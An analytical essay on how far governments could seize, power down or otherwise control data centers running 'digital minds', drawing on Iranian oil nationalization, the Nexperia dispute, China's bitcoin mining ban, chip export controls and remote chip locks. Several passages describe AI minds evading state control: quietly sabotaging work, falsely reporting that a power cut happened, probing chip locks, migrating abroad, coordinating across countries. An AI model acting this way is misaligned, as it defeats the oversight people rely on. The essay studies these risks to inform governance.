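A government that cannot tolerate a blackout might take over the data centers instead and keep them running. It would then need the operators' skills, companies willing to sell it spare parts, and customers for whatever the machines produce. States have seized control of foreign companies' property before, and their gains varied enormously.

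### Oil that nobody would carry

In 1950 the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company produced more oil than any other company in the world, according to Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951), and its refinery at Abadan in southern Iran was the world's largest. From 1933 through 1948 the company paid Iran about £69 million and paid Britain £118 million in taxes, Painter and Brew report in *The Oil Issue in Iran* (2023). In the spring of 1951 the Iranian parliament nationalized the industry, and Mohammad Mosaddeq, who had led the campaign, became prime minister.

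The wells and the refinery stood on Iranian soil, and a new state company took over the workforce and equipment. But the big Western oil companies controlled the world's tankers and refused to carry Iranian oil. Anglo-Iranian sued refineries and distributors that bought it, and in July 1952 the British navy forced an Italian tanker carrying Iranian oil into the port of Aden. Exports had already fallen to zero by September 1951, according to *The Collapse Narrative* (2019), by the historian Gregory Brew. Iran's production fell 97%, from 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran*.

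Mosaddeq's advisers had told him that the West could not replace Iranian oil and would have to accept Iran's terms. Time magazine's reporters also thought Abadan's refining capacity would take long to replace. Both underestimated how much other producers could supply. Nineteen American oil companies formed a committee to pool supplies, and producers raised their output in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. By 1952 the world was producing 2.1 million barrels a day more than in 1950, an increase of over three times Iran's output before the dispute.

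Time magazine had doubted that Iranians could run the oil industry, because no more than 30 of the company's 300 top officials were Iranian and most of those were administrators. When the British staff left that autumn, most industrial countries refused to let their own technicians replace them. But Iran could sell almost no oil abroad, so it did not need to run its refinery at full capacity, and nobody found out whether Iranian engineers could have done it.

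Mosaddeq had chances to settle. In February 1953 Britain and the United States offered to leave Iranians in charge of the industry if Iran paid compensation and sold its oil through an international consortium. He refused. In his memoirs he wrote that anyone who signed such a deal would have been accused of treason, even if a court had set the compensation at the minimum. The public commitment that had brought him to power kept him from accepting what was probably the best offer he could get.

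The boycott alone did not bring Mosaddeq down. Farming made up about 80% of Iran's economy, two good harvests reduced the need for imports, and the government covered its deficit by issuing money. Brew thinks Iran might have managed without oil if Mosaddeq had been able to keep the country politically stable. But American officials feared a collapse that would end in communist rule, and in August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow him.

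In 1954 the next government made an agreement with a consortium of foreign oil companies. Anglo-Iranian, soon renamed British Petroleum, held 40%, five American companies together held another 40%, and Shell and a French company held the rest. Iran still formally owned its oil, but for most of the next twenty years the companies decided how much of it to produce and sell.

### Why the same move worked in the 1970s

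Two decades later, governments across the Middle East, North Africa and Latin America took over their oil industries and kept them. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard Business School, had just explained the "obsolescing bargain", his term for the way a foreign company's position tends to weaken over time. Before it invests, a company can go elsewhere, so the host country has to offer generous terms. Once it has built a mine or drilled wells, it cannot take them away, and local people learn how to do the work. The project also looks less risky once it has succeeded, so the old terms begin to seem too generous and the host demands more.

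Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and $50 million a year to run, and brings in $250 million a year. A company that wants a 10% return will not build it unless it can keep $100 million of the $200 million yearly profit, so the host government can take at most the other $100 million. Once the mine is built, the company is better off staying as long as it earns anything above its running costs, so the host could demand almost $200 million a year.

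But Anglo-Iranian's wells and refinery were just as immovable in 1951, so sunk investment cannot be the whole explanation. The oil market had also changed. In 1951 the United States could still produce more oil, and other Gulf states increased production and supplied Iran's old markets, as The Foreign Service Journal (2017) points out. By the early 1970s demand had caught up, and American wells were producing at full capacity. Iran's neighbors had also joined it in OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, and wanted the same thing. When Algeria, Iraq and Libya took over foreign companies' fields, other exporters were more likely to copy them than to undercut them. After Libya took British Petroleum's fields in 1971, the company again threatened buyers with lawsuits, but Libya found buyers.

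The producing countries had more engineers of their own by then, but they still hired foreign ones. Iran's 1973 agreement with the consortium put the state company in charge of production and refining, and the foreign companies became its customers, according to EBSCO. The state company still needed their expertise in finding and extracting oil. A government can therefore gain control before its own people have all the necessary skills, as long as those who have them want to keep doing business with it.

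Vernon's reasoning is less reliable for industries where technology changes quickly. A company that regularly introduces new products and techniques still has something to withhold after it has built its factory. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin studied foreign-owned manufacturers in developing countries and found little sign that their bargaining position weakened over time the way mining companies' did.

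Nobody can move a data center's building, substation or cooling system, but the chips, which account for most of the cost of a large AI site, become outdated within a few years. An oil field, by contrast, is still valuable twenty years after its seizure. If the work new chips can do per unit of electricity doubles every two years, then six years after seizing a data center, a government that cannot buy new chips will get an eighth as much work from its electricity as competitors that can. A government that seizes a data center therefore needs to stay on good terms with whoever makes the next generation of chips.

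### Half a chipmaker each

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia without sending guards to its factories. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, was owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. It makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which often cost only cents, though a car may contain hundreds. The Dutch economics minister feared that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe, so he invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. Within days, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

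China's government responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, in Germany and Britain, but cut up and packaged many of them at a plant in Dongguan in southern China. That plant had handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The headquarters later stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, accusing the Chinese unit of ignoring its instructions. By the end of October, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and other carmakers had warned that they might have to do the same.

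China began to allow some exports in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. The court's measures remained in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of its company. Each side still had half a production line and looked for substitutes for the other half. The head of the Chinese unit told Yicai in September 2026 that it had begun looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025, had gradually rebuilt its supply chain, and had the Dongguan plant working again. He has an interest in making the recovery sound complete, but parts this simple could plausibly be replaced within a year.

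The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. In July the two governments agreed to encourage the companies to settle it through talks, as Wang reports in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (2026). But by September a Chinese court had frozen up to 2.14 billion yuan (about €270 million) of Nexperia's assets in a case brought by Wingtech, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations. In November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to interfere with the officials who now oversee Nexperia. The officials are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but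 they deny planning to divide the company. Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70% of their value this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

The Dutch government got much of what it wanted in Europe, but it had no authority in China, where the missing part of the production line was. Iran in 1951 had the whole production line but no way to reach customers, and its neighbors were glad to sell to those customers instead. The oil producers of the 1970s had no such neighbors. Skills seem to have mattered least, because governments that could still sell the product could usually hire skilled people.

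A country that controls a part others lack may not keep its advantage for long. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that such leverage over the AI supply chain could be "a depreciating asset", because a country may be able to use it only once before the other side finds new suppliers. The Nexperia case fits this so far, but replacing a packaging plant for diodes is much easier than replacing a manufacturer of the most advanced AI chips.

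### A data center with three nationalities

A data center in Malaysia may belong to an American company and run on chips that another American company designed and a Taiwanese one made. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) therefore divides a country's control over AI computing into three levels: how much of it is on the country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. The study covered nine large American, Chinese and European cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. At the end of 2024, they offered AI chips for rent in 132 places across 33 countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* and a New York Times article in the NZ Herald give the breakdown.

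| Level | Count |
|---|---|
| Territory | 26 hubs in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the European Union and 57 elsewhere |
| Operator | 87 hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese and 6 by European |
| Chips | Mostly from Nvidia, including at all but 3 of the 19 hubs that Chinese companies run abroad |

There are 84 hubs outside the United States and China. European companies run only six hubs in total, so American and Chinese companies must run at least 78 of the 84. If a country counts as sovereign only when a domestic company runs a hub on its soil, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Very few would qualify if the chips also had to be domestic.

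These figures count large and small hubs equally, and they leave out smaller local providers and the sites AI companies build for themselves. The concentration is greater when measured by computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Together, all the large AI data centers that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic.

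Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. The true share of value may well be higher, because the researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was 75%. Domestic companies operated 11% of the total.

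Several governments can claim authority over the same building. The host state has authority over what happens on its territory, and the operator's home state over its own companies, wherever they work. Richardson and colleagues point out that which claim prevails depends on whether the company cooperates and which government can enforce its orders.

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India does not apply those sanctions, and Nayara's refinery, offices and staff were all in India. Nayara sued in a Delhi court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff. The Indian state could not have restored them itself, but Microsoft did not want to put its large business in India at risk. A government in India's position may have had more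 leverage from Microsoft's sales in the country than from its servers.

American cloud companies sell packages that promise foreign governments more sovereignty, for example by storing data locally or having local staff run the service. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these packages give countries more control over some things but often rearrange their dependence. Brookings (2026) accepts some dependence as unavoidable and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it relies on others, spreads its purchases among several suppliers and insists on technical standards that make it easier to switch. This makes sense for a country that wants to avoid what happened to Nayara, but it would help less if the digital minds at all the suppliers had agreed to act together.

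### What soldiers would find in the building

A government that seizes a data center may find that the building's owner does not own the computers inside. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) reports that about 40% of data centers are shared buildings, in which one company provides power, cooling and security for other companies' machines. Those customers could have encrypted their data, which S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* describes as a way for the data's owner to keep control of it, because nobody without authorization can read it. If the keys are in another country, the government can erase the machines and use them for something else, but it has not acquired the services that were running on them, such as a payment system.

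Keeping the machines running is also harder than guarding them. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips in 2024, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Problems with the chips or their memory caused more than half of the interruptions. But Meta's staff had to intervene in a major way only three times, because software handled the rest. A government that took over such a site would need that software and a few people who understood it, but not thousands of engineers.

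In a digital society, those people might already be in the building, as programs. Unlike the British engineers, who could leave Abadan by ship, minds with no copies elsewhere cannot leave a data center after soldiers have cut its network cables. They could still refuse to work, or do the work badly in ways a slower supervisor would not notice. If the government had the encryption keys, it might delete the uncooperative minds and start copies saved before the dispute began. That could well work, but it would be a form of forced labor, and other digital societies would probably hear of it before deciding where to build.

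Most of these difficulties disappear if the government only wants to stop the machines, because anyone with access to the substation can cut their power.

### The power to disconnect

Some governments are giving themselves a quicker way to stop a data center than sending soldiers. In June 2025 the governor of Texas signed Senate Bill 6, which applies to new customers that draw at least 75 megawatts, about as much as 75,000 American homes use. Those that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the power company reduce their supply when the grid operator has to disconnect customers to prevent a wider failure. During an emergency, the grid operator can also require large data centers with backup generators to switch them on or use less electricity.

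The law makes it practical to cut power to one large site without blacking out the neighborhood. Officials may do this when the grid is in trouble, but not for reasons such as unpaid taxes or a violation of an AI law. To disconnect data centers for those reasons, Texas would probably need new legislation, and its legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years. Unless the governor called a special session, minds running at 1,000 times human speed might have about 1,600 subjective years to prepare between sessions.

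The law is meant to protect the grid, so a data center complies with an order once it stops drawing grid power. It can switch to its generators and keep its computers running. A government that wanted to slow down a digital society would have to control the generators as well.

Many operators are now building their own power plants, mainly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. OpenAI's large site in Texas has a natural gas plant, according to the NZ Herald. The grid operator can't cut power to a site that produces all its own electricity, but closing a valve on the pipeline would cut off its gas. A gas plant that supplies one gigawatt at 50% efficiency burns about 4.5 million cubic meters of gas a day. To run for a week without the pipeline, the operator would have to store about a third of the cargo of a large liquefied-gas tanker. It could do so, but not secretly, and the tanks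 would need a permit.

On-site gas therefore affects which official can stop the machines more than it affects whether anyone can. That still matters to a slow state, which may have spent years on rules and equipment for disconnecting customers from the grid, only to find that another agency, with different powers, oversees the pipelines.

Other sources would give a digital society more independence. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, though a gigawatt of steady solar power takes up many square kilometers of land that the police can reach. A nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. A digital society that owned one and could operate it without outside help would increase its endurance time from days to well over a year, and a state that wanted to cut it off would have to enter a nuclear plant against its operators' will. The easiest time to prevent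 this is before anyone builds the reactor, when the state can still refuse a license without reducing its own electricity supply.

### Chips with a remote lock

Engineers could also build the means of control into the chips. Under one proposal, chips would help prove where they are. A trusted server would send the chip a message, and the chip would return an answer that no other device could produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than 150 kilometers away. A more ambitious proposal is remote licensing, in which a chip would need a new digital permit every few weeks and would slow down or stop without one. Sastry and colleagues list such remote enforcement among the possible ways to govern AI through computing hardware, along with designs that would require several parties to consent before anyone could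 start a risky training run.

Location checks are closer to ordinary use than remote licensing. In May 2025 US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced chips for export, mainly to catch smugglers. Congress had not passed it by the beginning of 2026. By then Nvidia had developed software to estimate a chip's location, but installing it was optional for customers. Remote licensing was still a proposal, and Nvidia opposed anything like it. When Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 about possible back doors in its chips, it replied publicly that its products had no "kill switches" and should not have any.

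The owner of a locked chip would depend on whoever issues the permits, most likely the company that designed the chip or that company's government. The locks would give the United States another form of physical leverage. They would also let a foreign government switch off data centers in a country like Malaysia, which is close to what Krasner means by a loss of Vattelian sovereignty. Such countries would have good reason to buy chips without locks, and Sastry and colleagues list this incentive to turn to other suppliers among the risks of governing AI through hardware.

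A chip's lock also has to withstand attacks by the minds that run on the chip. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a permit that lasts 30 days would last 82 subjective years, so these minds could spend decades looking for a flaw before each renewal. They would find a circuit harder to change than a program, because changing a circuit takes tools and hands. But anyone who stole the key for issuing permits could keep banned chips running or shut down everyone else's, including those in hospitals.

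### When the police run on it too

All these methods rely on people and machines that carry out the government's orders. Vili Lehdonvirta noted in 2023, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, that even the British intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly keep their secrets on Amazon's cloud. If Britain had a serious dispute with Amazon, the agencies might be using Amazon's servers to discuss it. Encryption should prevent the company from reading what they write, but it would not keep the service running if Amazon withdrew it.

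In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the systems of Anthropic, an important AI supplier to the American government, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out, and Anthropic went to court. The government thought its armed forces needed that long even though it had other AI companies to turn to, and a state with only one supplier could not have set a deadline at all.

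Dependence could also weaken a cutoff order before it reached the substation. Suppose a minister decides to halve a digital society's power. An AI system drafts the order, another checks whether it is lawful, and the grid operator's software works out which switches to open. If the digital society runs these systems, it learns of the decision as soon as the minister asks for a draft. Without disobeying, it could find real legal problems with the order or accurately warn that the cut might destabilize the grid, and the minister would have no quick way to tell whether it was exaggerating. If it wanted to deceive her, it could report that the power had been cut when it had not.

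In December 2015, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff could no longer rely on their computers, so they drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they still knew how to use them.

The same measures would let a government open a switch even when the software that normally controls it would keep it closed. The government would need crews who practice without that software, a way to reach them outside the digital society's networks, and police who can get to the site with printed maps. These measures cost little compared with a data center. But in most years they would look like a waste of money, and an AI system that helps write the budget could correctly point out that nobody had used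 them.

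## Whether a digital economy could move or rebuild beyond a state's reach

A crew that can open a substation's switches by hand has leverage only over the digital minds whose computers that substation powers, and those minds may have moved before the crew arrives. They could move to hardware in another country, where a different government controls the land and power, as China's bitcoin mining industry did after the country banned mining in 2021. They could also one day run on hardware that machines build, repair and power without human help, somewhere no state could interrupt it, though this exists only in forecasts.

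### Six months to get out of China

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess solutions to a numerical puzzle. Whoever solves it first adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and earns new coins. The work needs cheap electricity and little else, and for years China was the main place to do it. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, put China's share of the world's mining power at 75.5% in September 2019. By April 2021, two months before the Chinese government banned mining, that share had fallen to 46%, while the American and Kazakh shares had grown.

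The computing power of the world's miners fell to 57 exahashes per second on June 27 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It was back at 194 by December 21, almost its level before the ban, and set a record of 248 in February 2022. By these figures, the network lost about 70% of its power and recovered in under six months. The one-day low exaggerates the loss, because analysts infer computing power from how quickly new batches appear, which depends partly on luck. The center's country figures imply averages of about 120 in both June and August, a loss closer to 40%.

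The two Cambridge reports give these shares of world mining:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Miners who chose Kazakhstan soon had trouble with another government. Power failures in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown during the unrest of January 2022 forced them to suspend work, and the state then raised their taxes and cracked down on unregistered operations.

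China's fall to zero and its return are less reliable than the other figures. The center gets its locations from companies that pool miners' work, and miners can hide their location with a virtual private network. Reported Chinese mining jumped from zero in August to 22% of the world total in September, far too fast for anyone to have found or built that many secret sites. The center thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, but used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites and hid their location until they felt safer. The fall in total computing power was real, though, because hiding a miner's location doesn't change the total.

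Underground mining has continued despite the ban. By late October 2025 China had recovered to 14% of world mining, or 145 exahashes per second, according to Hashrate Index figures in Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. That is three-quarters of the whole world's hashrate in December 2021, though power use has grown much less because newer machines make far more guesses per unit of electricity. The ban quickly ended large-scale, open mining but not mining altogether, which fits the earlier point that physical control works better on an economy than on individual fugitives.

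Bitcoin kept working when China banned mining. Its software makes the puzzle miners solve easier when fewer machines compete, and in early July 2021 it cut the difficulty by a record 28%. Miners outside China therefore earned more for the same work, which increased the incentive to set up in other countries.

Minds at a speed ratio of 1,000 would experience those six months as about 485 years. Six calendar months is also a long time to wait for replacement computers when a society has only a few days of diesel. The network recovered, but the miners who were shut down did not necessarily recover with it. American mining was already growing quickly before the ban, and some of the new capacity belonged to companies that had never been in China. A digital economy might similarly recover within months while many of the minds that lost their computers stayed switched off.

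### Why a data center is harder to move

Chinese miners were already used to moving their machines each year. They used mainly coal power in Xinjiang during the dry season, then moved to Sichuan for its cheap hydropower in the rainy season. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

A large AI data center is harder to move than a collection of cryptocurrency mining machines. A mining machine is not much bigger than a shoebox. It exchanges very little data with the outside world and none with the machines around it, and its owner can switch it off at any moment without spoiling unfinished work. The chips in a large AI data center work together by the tens of thousands and constantly exchange data over special cables. One rack of Nvidia's recent systems weighs well over a ton and draws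 about 120 kilowatts, some 40 times as much as a mining machine, so it needs liquid cooling and a building designed for it, which can take years to put up. Taking advanced chips across a border may also require an American license, which no miner needed.

Unlike cryptocurrency miners, whose valuable property was their machines, digital minds can leave without their chips. A digital society's valuable property is mostly software, which it can copy abroad in hours if someone there has spare computers. Spare computing capacity therefore limits such a move more than shipping does.

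Suppose 10% of the suitable chips outside a country are idle. If the country hosts 5% of the world's chips, all its digital minds can leave, because the idle chips elsewhere make up 9.5% of the world total. If it hosts 40%, the idle chips make up only 6%, enough to run 15% of its minds at full speed or all of them at 15% of their usual speed. If it hosts three-quarters, roughly the United States' share of the most advanced clusters in 2025, only 3% could leave at full speed. A large host can therefore make much stronger threats against its digital minds than a small one can, even if the two have identical laws and power grids.

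This advantage lasts only until other countries build more data centers, and whether they can do so depends on who will sell them chips.

### Blocking a chain and closing every door

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state can coerce others through networks that were supposed to benefit everyone. Networks such as international finance tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

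Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and Europe, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil. They stress that a government with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey.

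Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are such hubs in the chip industry. The United States claims authority over some chips made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology, and in 2020 it used this claim to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also pressed the Dutch government, which since 2019 has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China.

Every link in the chip supply chain is necessary, so any government that controls one can stop finished chips from reaching a buyer, whatever the other governments want. A government that hosts data centers lacks this power, because a digital society it turns away can go elsewhere unless every other host also refuses it.

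### Four years of American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of many tools for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips that the rules still allowed, and a year later the government restricted those too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, China could still buy some advanced chips under license, rent computing from third parties, and get equipment, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff.

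In December 2025 President Trump partly reopened the trade by announcing that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, and that the US government would take a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Earning money from a chokepoint gives a state a reason to keep it partly open. A month later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing license applications case by case instead of usually refusing them (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the chip. China would have had a reason to, since H200 purchases by Chinese companies take sales from Huawei.

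Smuggling has further weakened US control over chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also discussed Megaspeed, a customer under US government investigation. Nvidia learned of the investigation in 2024 and then found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

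Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators that Nvidia had developed software to help detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He has an interest in sharing the blame, but the Megaspeed episode partly supports him, because a seller that needs the customer's permission to see the chips it sold cannot know where they are.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is around a million chips if each one, with its share of the cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts.

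Chinese companies could also rent chips in Southeast Asia instead of smuggling them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) mentions both routes among lawmakers' concerns. Renting matters more for digital minds because they would never need physical access to the hardware.

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply chips to a foreign data center that provides a lot of remote computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule therefore combines the panopticon effect with the chokepoint effect, and it partly addresses the problem that satellite images of a data center don't show whose programs run inside.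 Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters also need licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

The department skipped the usual notice and comment period, which shows that even a large bureaucracy can act quickly once it has the legal authority. But for existing customers, the deadline to get a license or cut off access is February 17, 2027. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, and it expects Chinese laboratories to train more models in China.

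These controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for China without stopping it. Smuggling is less useful to a digital society than it looks, because it only moves chips from one state to another that will tolerate them. A million smuggled chips still need buildings and more than a gigawatt of electricity, and they get both in China because its government does not want to enforce American law.

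### What rivals give away and a supplier can restore

Suppose a site would earn a digital society $10 billion a year before paying the host country, and hosting costs that country $1 billion a year. A host without rivals could demand nearly all of the $10 billion. If a second country has an equally good site, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $1 billion. If moving would cost the society the equivalent of $2 billion a year once it has built its data center, the host can then raise the price to about $3 billion before the society leaves.

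A state that hosts digital minds could ask them for obedience instead of money. But if it insists on inspections or limits on how fast they run, it loses them to a state that does not.

Now suppose that both countries need chips from a third, which licenses them only to hosts that charge at least $6 billion. Neither host can then undercut the other below that price, so the society has to pay it. This restores leverage over the society, but the leverage belongs first to the country that controls the chips. That country may keep much of the gain, as the United States proposed to do with its 25% fee, and leave the hosts only the rest.

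Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to limit how many advanced chips most countries could import. No administration enforced that plan, so the United States has so far acted against host countries a few at a time.

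Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to jointly control AI chips. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their report lists about 400 open research questions, including how governments could use specialized chips to enforce a long moratorium and what computing they would need to monitor. If the Off Switch worked, a digital society could not play one host state against another. But the powers that would have to share it, above all the United States and China, are now trying to restrict each other's supply of chips.

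Bostrom and Shulman describe a problem that even cooperative governments would face. They expect that large groups of AI agents with identical goals, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group, could spread across several countries, so that no state acting alone could threaten the group. If one country shut down every member on its soil, the rest would carry on as before. But the group would still need chips, so governments along the supply chain could constrain it even when its host countries could not.

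A chokepoint also weakens with use. Nexperia's Chinese unit found other wafers within about a year, but its parts are simple, whereas the most advanced lithography machine has around 100,000 components. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype that could produce the required ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first ones. If they are right, China will have needed about eight years from the first broad controls. That is a fairly long time for a government to keep an advantage, but it is several times the length of the whole digital era in Hanson's scenario.

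### When machines can build the machines

A digital economy is self-sufficient if it can run, repair and expand its physical infrastructure without human labor or consent. An economy may need one without the other. For example, a fully automated mine needs no miners, but it still needs the government's permission to operate if the police can close its gate.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow without human workers. Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's mental work at a competitive cost, and argues that such AI could also operate robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks.

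Binder's calculation uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. A standard way to write the problem is

x = Ax + gBx

where x lists how much each industry produces in a year, A says how much of every product the industries use up or wear out per unit of output, B says how much machinery and building they need to have in place, and g is the growth rate. Output has to cover what the industries use up (Ax) plus the new equipment they need to grow (gBx). The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest g that all the industries can sustain together. With a single product the arithmetic is simple. If making one unit a year uses up 0.4 units and requires 0.87 units of equipment, then g = 0.6 / 0.87, or about 0.69, and output doubles in a year.

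Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American methods would double in size about once a year. Today's economy cannot grow that fast because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they make. If an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months. Construction delays lengthen the shortest doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Minerals have little effect, since mining is only about 1% of output. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would push the doubling time toward two years.

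Growth would be slower at first because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, electricity supply takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

Denain and Rivière (2026) provide a useful check in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, because they assume ordinary people still run the factories. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. If all reducers of the scarcest types went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids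 a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, while making more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative post, also estimates that soon after AGI, physical capital would double about once a year. It considers a doubling time of weeks plausible at the limits of technology.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
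|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The em economy | About a month |
| Binder | Output of a fully automated economy | About a year |
| Binder | Electricity supply at the start | About four years, then two |
| Forethought | Physical capital soon after AGI | About a year |
| Denain and Rivière | Output of drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots after a surge in demand, with human workers | 10 to 16 months |

Hanson's figure differs from the others by a factor of about twelve. A year seems safer to plan around because it comes from records of what factories use. But Binder deliberately holds technology at its 2017 level and expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, once AI minds outnumber human ones.

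A digital economy that can grow without adding human workers may still depend on the ones it has. Binder points out that if people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more of them. The remaining 5% therefore does little to limit growth, but a government could still halt production by ordering the people who do that task to stop working.

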